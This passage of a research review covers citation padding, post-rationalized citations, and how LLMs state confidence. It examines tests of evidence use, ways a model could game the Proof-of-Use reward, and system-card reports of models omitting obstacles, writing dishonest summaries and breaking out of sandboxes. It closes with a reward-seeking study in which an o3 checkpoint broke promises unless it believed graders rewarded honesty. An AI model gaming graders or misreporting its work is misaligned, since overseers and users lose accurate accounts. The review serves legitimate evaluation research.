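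Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations and rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation increase in diversity. In a separate set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, the corresponding changes were −6.5 and +11.7 points.

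The experts disliked repeated citations of the same paper, which raise the number of citations without adding sources. Adding a new but useless source also raises the diversity of sources, which has the opposite effect, so we can't conclude from this that all padding backfires with experts.

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open language models, which saw the answers but not the sources. All four preferred diverse citations on the SciArena pairs, by 5 to 8 points. They were also sensitive to how references looked. On the smaller set, giving references the wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles made the judges less likely to choose an answer, by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, cost an answer only 2 to 4 points. A neat reference that leads to the wrong paper would therefore lose very little with these judges.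 (Earlier tests likewise found that fake citations can sway a judge's choice.)

A randomized experiment can isolate the effect of a citation better than votes can. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people saw relevant links, and others saw links taken from other participants' questions.

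Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. The answers were at most three sentences long, however, and five citations may look more natural in a long report. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People checked the links in only 10% of the answers that had any. When they checked random ones, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that irrelevant citations raise trust mainly among readers who don't check them.

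### Padding in long research reports

Long reports give a model far more room for padding. *OmniScientist* (2025) found that literature reviews with more citations consistently got higher preference scores, even when they discussed each source only briefly. Reviews that interpreted a few important works in depth often scored lower. The paper observed this pattern in the submissions but did not use the kind of controls that Hou and colleagues did, so length or broader coverage might explain part of it.

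Automatic graders can create a similar incentive for research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training such agents, includes instructions for two citation judges. One gives a recall score of 0 to any uncited sentence that makes a factual claim in need of a citation. The other accepts a cited passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence.

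An agent optimized for these scores would benefit from attaching a loosely related source to every sentence. In the example about the seasons, the second judge would accept the general article on the solar system if it mentions the tilt of Earth's axis, even though the reader already has the textbook.

Measures of citation accuracy have the same gap. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from a framework called FACT, in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. Adding accurate but redundant citations for the simplest facts would raise these percentages without correcting any bad ones, just as adding trivially true claims raises factual precision.

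*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) comes closest to observing padding in agents' reports. It had research agents revise their own drafts and counted the claims before and after. One agent, LC ODR, made notably more claims after reflecting on its draft, but the number of supported claims didn't grow in proportion. By contrast, OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised, and 68% of the reports that Sonar DR wrote after reflecting had no citations at all.

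These agents were revising text, not training against a grader, so the results can't show that a reward taught LC ODR to add weak claims. The results also don't separate useful citations from redundant ones. A direct test of padding would remove a report's citations one at a time and count how many could be removed without leaving any claim unsupported.

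## Tests of whether a cited passage was used

A specification can require that a cited source exists, that it supports the claim, and that it contributed to the answer. Database searches can expose invented references, and entailment checkers can estimate whether a source supports the claim, but neither shows whether the model would have written the same sentence without the source.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the statement causally depends on the document. Their example is a system that answers "What is the capital of Germany?" after fetching two passages, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's nightlife.

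Almost any language model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model picks a passage that says Berlin is the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that relied on the passage. Even a perfect entailment checker would accept this decorative citation.

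### The planting test

A model can give the same output whether or not it used the passage it cites, so researchers have to change the input. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for those words, then asked the question again. The added words don't make the passage a good source, so if the citation moves to that passage, the model is probably matching words.

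One study tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions answered from Wikipedia. The researchers planted copied words in a passage and checked whether the model cited that passage when it repeated them. It did so 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated document, 57% when the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The researchers didn't rerun the model without the planted words, so some of these citations might have appeared anyway.

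Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control without planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, their base model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the answer already cited. With planted words, it did so 79% to 90% of the time, so the planted words did not raise the rate.

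The paper's main test avoids this problem. The model answers from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. A program picks the run of four consecutive words in a sentence that has the most characters and appends it to a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. The model then answers again, and the program finds the sentence closest to the original and checks its citation. Removing the four words restores the original input, so the control rate is zero.

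In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still among the passages.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to find right answers also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents trained from it. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of them was rewarded for citing the right passage. The table shows how often a sentence's citation moved to the altered passage.

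| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the base model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, and even there it was not significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test. The tests could have missed smaller improvements. On Natural Questions, for example, the data are compatible with Search-R1 having cut the base model's rate by almost half.

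The agents had also learned to search over several turns, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. So the results don't rule out better citations when the agents can search for themselves.

A moved citation is also weaker evidence than the term "post-rationalization" suggests. The model may have got Ledger's name from the article and picked the wrong passage only when adding the citation. Conversely, a model that answers from memory but chooses its citations carefully would pass the test. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may also cite the altered passage because it does contain the planted words and the instructions say to use the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. It fits the Ledger case poorly, since the planted words break off before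 naming the role.

### Changing the fact in the passage

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages is a more direct test of where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number from the answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. They counted an answer with the false number as coming from the passages and one with the original number as coming from memory.

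Five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from ASQA. Of the answers that could be classified, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers.

But some of these models may have read the passage and rejected it. When the false date was 2 to 5 years off, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time. When it was 120 to 200 years off, the model did so 16.3% of the time, as one would expect if it found the date implausible. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the date in the passage and the one it recalled, and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

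The test can also wrongly count a passage as used, because a model that follows a false date might have relied on memory when the passage was correct. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Abbas and colleagues report that entailment checkers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. They explain this by suggesting that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it remembers. That is a good reason to expect checkers to fail on ordinary passages, but it doesn't fit this experiment, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered dates and a competent checker should have rejected those answers. The checkers apparently missed a changed number, which is a more basic fault.

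Removing a passage is simpler than altering one. *ProvenAI* (2026) defines a source's influence by whether removing it changes the answer or its citations. It scores influence separately from correctness and from whether the citations match the expected sources. But a model can often get the same fact from another passage or from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how much removing a passage lowered the probability of the claim, and this measure separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

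### Whether the reader needs to know

One could object that none of this matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is true, because that reader can open the passage about Germany's capital and confirm the answer regardless of how the model produced it.

For checking facts, the objection is largely right. The passage is evidence about Berlin whether or not the model used it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far in claiming that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. The danger is selective citation, where a model that decides on its answer before looking for support may cite the one passage that agrees and ignore four that don't. The reader then finds support for the claim but never learns that it is disputed. A specification can address this by requiring the model to report conflicting passages, without measuring whether it used the ones it cites.

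Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, sort the uses of attribution by the kind each requires. Question answering and fact checking require corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the output. Paying authors whose work shaped an output and confirming that a model no longer depends on deleted data require contributive attribution, which identifies what influenced the output. Debugging a model requires both kinds.

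Their examples of influence mainly concern training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. If a company corrects its price list, an assistant that answers from memory may keep quoting the old price, so the company needs to know whether changing the source changes the answer.

Whether a model used a passage also matters when the citation is supposed to explain a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a legal model that cites a real, accurate authority on which its verdict doesn't depend. A lawyer could confirm the citation and still prepare an appeal against the wrong reason. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex for simple checks of support. That is a weaker reason to test for use, since a model can rely on a document and still misread it.

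A model can satisfy the specification "Cite a source that supports each claim" by finding sources after writing its answer, but this would violate "cite the sources on which the answer is based".

### Proof-of-Use

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, tried to train research agents to depend on their evidence. They call it tool-call hacking when an agent earns high rewards by calling search tools in the right format and answering correctly, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

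Their main example is DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers. When they trained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is poor tool use, but the agent could still have relied on the search results. Another test gave stronger evidence: when they replaced a tool's results with the word "content", the agent claimed to have found information. They say this was typical but give no rate.

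*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar problem by having a language model judge whether an agent's reasoning made proper use of the search results it had just received. Search-R1 scored 61% on average, while a version with an added reward for format scored 36%, with almost the same accuracy. The second version often went straight to its next search without discussing the results.

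In Proof-of-Use, the agent must begin each reasoning step after a search by stating whether the results were helpful, and if so, which passages helped. Its total reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citation.** A step earns 1 if its format is valid, its citations agree with its verdict and the cited passages exist. Otherwise it earns −1.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The trainers alter the results of one step and measure the change in the model's probability of calling them helpful.
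- **Answer.** A judge scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and the answer also gets a score for correctness. The weight shifts from support to correctness as the agent improves.

If the agent called the results helpful, the trainers replace the cited passages with off-topic text and reward a fall in the probability. If it called them unhelpful, they replace one result with an invented but relevant passage and reward a rise. For example, a fall from 90% to 20% gives a reward of 0.7. With perfect citations and an answer reward of 0.8, the total reward is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.83.

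The trained agent scored 67.2 on HotpotQA according to a language-model judge, compared with 61.7 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. It also led on the six other question sets. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on worked examples written by GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. But a model trained only on those examples scored 45.5.

The evidence for the separate rewards is weaker. Without the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed. A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed learning and lowered final performance. Altering the evidence at two steps per answer instead of one made training steadier and improved the result, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that the sensitivity reward helps. They also compared a run without that reward but don't discuss its result, and they didn't try removing the citation reward. Better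 answers don't prove that the agent relied more on its evidence.

### Gaming a reward for using evidence

The sensitivity reward depends on the verdict about the passages, not on the final answer. An agent could detect both kinds of alteration from topic alone, so it could learn to call on-topic passages helpful and off-topic ones unhelpful, then answer from memory.

The reward also favors extreme verdicts. An agent that is 60% sure its results are helpful can earn at most 0.6 from a fall in that probability, while one that claims to be 99% sure can earn 0.99. Citing extra passages could also raise the reward, because the trainers replace whatever the agent cites. If it cites every passage, they remove all its evidence, which should make the probability fall further. The agent is also rewarded for believing the invented replacements, which needn't be true.

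Rewards based on the other tests would have their own loopholes. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing a model in training when its citation follows planted words, but they haven't tried it. A model could avoid the penalty by citing the first passage for every sentence, because the planted words always go into an uncited passage. A reward for repeating altered dates would teach a model to accept false sources. If the grader accepted only answers that omit the true date, it would also discourage Qwen2.5-14B's habit of reporting both dates and objecting, which is the most useful response for a reader.

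Ma and colleagues don't report testing whether a model gamed their sensitivity reward. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained an agent with a reward from a small judge that scored whether its reasoning used the search results. When they applied this reward from the start, the agent's score for using evidence averaged 76.6% and its accuracy averaged 43.3%. When they first trained the agent on correct answers alone and then gradually introduced the reward, the figures were 69.7% and 44.7%. They conclude that the agent had learned to hack the reward when it was introduced too early.

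However, the drop in accuracy is small, and the agent was as accurate as Search-R1, which was trained without the reward. The small judge also supplied the scores in both training and testing, so the higher score could mean that the agent uses evidence better or that it is better at appearing to. A stronger test would be to train an agent on the sensitivity reward, then change dates in its passages and check whether its answers change with its verdicts.

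## Measurements of released models

Few people outside the large developers can retrain a leading model, so outside researchers mostly measure released models. They can find out how often a model leaves out important facts, or how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy, but not whether a grader used in training caused these problems.

Such measurements can still show which models would score well under a specification. Choosing a model by its score on an honesty test is similar to best-of-n selection, except that the choice is among models rather than answers.

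### Precision and coverage in Formula 1

Factual precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Measuring omissions requires a full list of the facts that matter, which most questions don't have. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1, where such a list exists. A program uses timing data to derive when each driver stopped, which tyres they changed to, where they finished and whether a tactic worked. A model receives the data behind one decision and has to explain that decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese.

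A language model then extracts claims of fixed types from the explanation, and a program checks each one against the data. Precision P is the share of claims that the data support. Coverage C (usually called recall) is the share of the listed facts that the explanation states correctly. The combined score is their harmonic mean, 2PC/(P + C).

Suppose the list for one driver has six facts. An explanation that includes only the fact that the driver stopped twice has a precision of 100%, a coverage of 17% and a combined score of 29%. One that covers all six facts, five of them correctly, scores 83% on all three measures.

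The table shows the results in percent for six commercial and open models.

| Model | English: precision | Coverage | Combined | Portuguese: precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7 | 73.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 52.8 | 65.4 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 46.9 | 59.8 | 85.5 | 48.3 | 61.7 |
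| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.0 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 85.0 | 49.3 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 62.7 |

The paper's abstract highlights that the most precise model, Grok 4.3, covers only 46% of the facts and comes last on the combined score, but it doesn't mention that this result is for Portuguese. In English, Grok covers 84% and comes first. In Portuguese, Grok leads on precision by only 0.1 points, and five of the six combined scores are within about four points of each other. Claude has the clearest reversal in Portuguese, ranking last on precision but first on the combined score. In English, DeepSeek ranks last on precision but third on the combined score.

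Grok's figures show the problem with measuring only precision better than the ranking does. Between English and Portuguese, its average number of claims fell from 8.9 to 4.3 and its coverage almost halved, but its precision rose slightly, so a grader using precision alone would have missed both declines.

The size of the drop is less certain. A content filter blocked 71 of the 207 English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so the models didn't all answer the same set. In another test, Santillana asked five of the models, in English, to state every fact the data supported. Average coverage fell from 60% to 47%, which Santillana takes as proof that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage. But Grok accounts for most of that fall. Its coverage went from 84% to 27%, while the average for the other four only went from about 55% to 52%. Such a large drop in response to a request for every fact looks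 like a fault in the test. One possible cause, which Santillana warns about, is that failed extractions silently count as zero coverage. This had reversed a ranking before a rerun. For the main results, a second extraction model ranked the systems in the same order as the first.

The basic pattern also appeared in weather forecasts written from official records. In English, Grok was again the most precise, at 94.5%, and had 50.8% coverage. DeepSeek was the least precise, at 86.4%, and had 85.0% coverage.

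A short answer can still cover most of the facts. Santillana fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on explanations that a program filled in from the fact list. The fine-tuned model covered 96.8% of the facts with 5.6 claims per answer, while GPT-5.5 covered 52.8% with 5.9. The small model had learned what was on the list, so its score is weak evidence of how well it explains anything else. A larger model trained on this measure could learn the list in the same way.

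A model could also add unsupported claims of types the checker didn't cover. One model named a driver's protected teammate as Verstappen and described what the move meant for the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the answer got a perfect precision score because the checker had no claim type for such statements.

### Stated confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions at one minute each.

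The main measure is the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and accuracy, so the table also gives the ECE. The last column, calculated for this report from the accuracy, is the Brier score a model would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
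| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

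More accurate models were mostly better calibrated, with clear exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. The volunteer had the lowest ECE but answered fewer questions correctly than most of the models in the upper half of the ranking.

The last three models in the table would have done as well or better by stating the same confidence for every question. That is a poor result, because the questions make a constant easy to beat. A model only has to state higher confidence about a square root, which it can calculate, than about a kiosk, which it can't see.

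On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly wrote 25%, although they were right far more often than that. The prompt had told them that 25 means guessing among four options, so the number may reflect the instructions as much as any estimate. (The volunteer got 28% of these questions right. If models did much better, the wrong options were probably easier to rule out than intended.)

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that more reasoning effort improves calibration in GPT-5. The Brier score does improve between low and standard effort, from 0.141 to 0.117, but the ECE goes from 0.078 to 0.067, which is within the variation between runs.

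In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. To see how the gap depends on difficulty, they built a set called LifeEval. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that any guess falls within the range, so the researchers can make the task harder by narrowing the range without changing anything else.

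The models were overconfident for the 1-year range, with an average confidence of 34.2% against an actual probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year range, at 80.5% against 92.0%. People show the same pattern. It can arise without any reward for sounding sure, because confidence that is only loosely tied to accuracy will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

LifeEval separates calibration from accuracy unusually well, because even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and nearly every model came close to that. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, at 53.0% and 53.8%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.267 and 0.025. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

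The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grows as the task gets harder. A model that always stated the same confidence would get a coefficient of about 1, because its confidence wouldn't fall with its accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 got 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 got 0.053. Haiku therefore behaved much like the constant forecaster from the theory section, except that its stated confidence was also far too high.

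Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on LifeEval and one of the highest on ConfidenceBench. Calibration appears to depend on both the model and the questions, so a specification that cites a calibration figure should name both. Michael and colleagues left out 54 answers in which models wrote things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of giving a usable answer. They had no rule for scoring these, so the study doesn't measure doubt expressed in words.

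### What developers report about their own models

Developers seem to publish little on calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call this an illustration rather than a full survey. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but the reports for later releases did not.

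System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, cover related behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, deception about coding work, and what the model does when its search tool is broken. No heading in its sections on hallucinations and alignment mentions hedging, citations or calibration. The card lists outside evaluations on alignment from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but none on hallucinations.

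In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, and that factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures compared with the version from three weeks earlier. OpenAI published these error rates only as a chart. Shorter answers are therefore not necessarily more accurate, though the update bundled several changes, so the result doesn't show whether brevity caused the errors.

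OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles they met when reporting on their work, and that OpenAI is investigating why. The confession training described earlier was meant to expose this kind of failure.

Anthropic's most relevant finding about citations does not include a rate. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise Anthropic ran in which expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. According to the card, the model cited literature "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overestimated how new its ideas were. This sounds like decorative citation, though the model was trying to solve a problem and was not being rewarded for citing.

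According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, Anthropic's June 2026 card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand, and they too are the developer's own measurements. Their meaning depends on what the test counted as dishonest.

Google reports fewer hallucinations for Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's safety report switches which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

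The hallucination figure most independent of developers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on the company's test of recall and hallucination was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If the test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, as the scale suggests, a model could score 54 by answering every question and getting 77% right, or by getting 54% right and abstaining on the rest. The first model would get 23% of the questions wrong and the second would get none wrong, so the share of abstentions needs reporting alongside the score.

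Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. But the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in ordinary use harder to predict.

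### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that admits doubt because readers need to know can produce the same text as one that does so because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

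1. They generate invented articles, papers and textbooks which state that graders reward one feature, such as a compact style of Python loop, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the ordinary style. They train one copy of the model on these documents.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each one uses the compact style.

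The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is the feature, G_f means that the grader prefers f in the documents, and D_¬f means that the other party prefers the opposite of f. If the first copy uses the compact style in 80% of tasks and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents for both copies describe both styles, so a gap can't arise just because the documents mention a style.

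Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognize this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said graders reward finished tasks, and 9% if they said graders reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

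The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward finished tasks. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model becoming honest when it believes honesty earns reward. Such a model could follow an honesty specification where it expects someone to check and ignore it elsewhere.

These checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The released model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on the compact loop style. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points.

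Højmark and colleagues tested three coding styles and the choice between honesty and finishing a task. They describe no test of hedging, citations or stated confidence, but their method would extend easily to these. One copy of a model could be given documents saying that graders count expressions of doubt while users want them only on weak claims, and another copy could be given documents with graders and users swapped. If the first copy hedged far more, its hedging would depend on its beliefs about the grader.

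A small gap wouldn't show that a model isn't gaming. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a grader through a narrow habit, without representing the grader. For example, a model that learned in training to attach three citations to every paragraph might keep doing so regardless of how the documents described graders.
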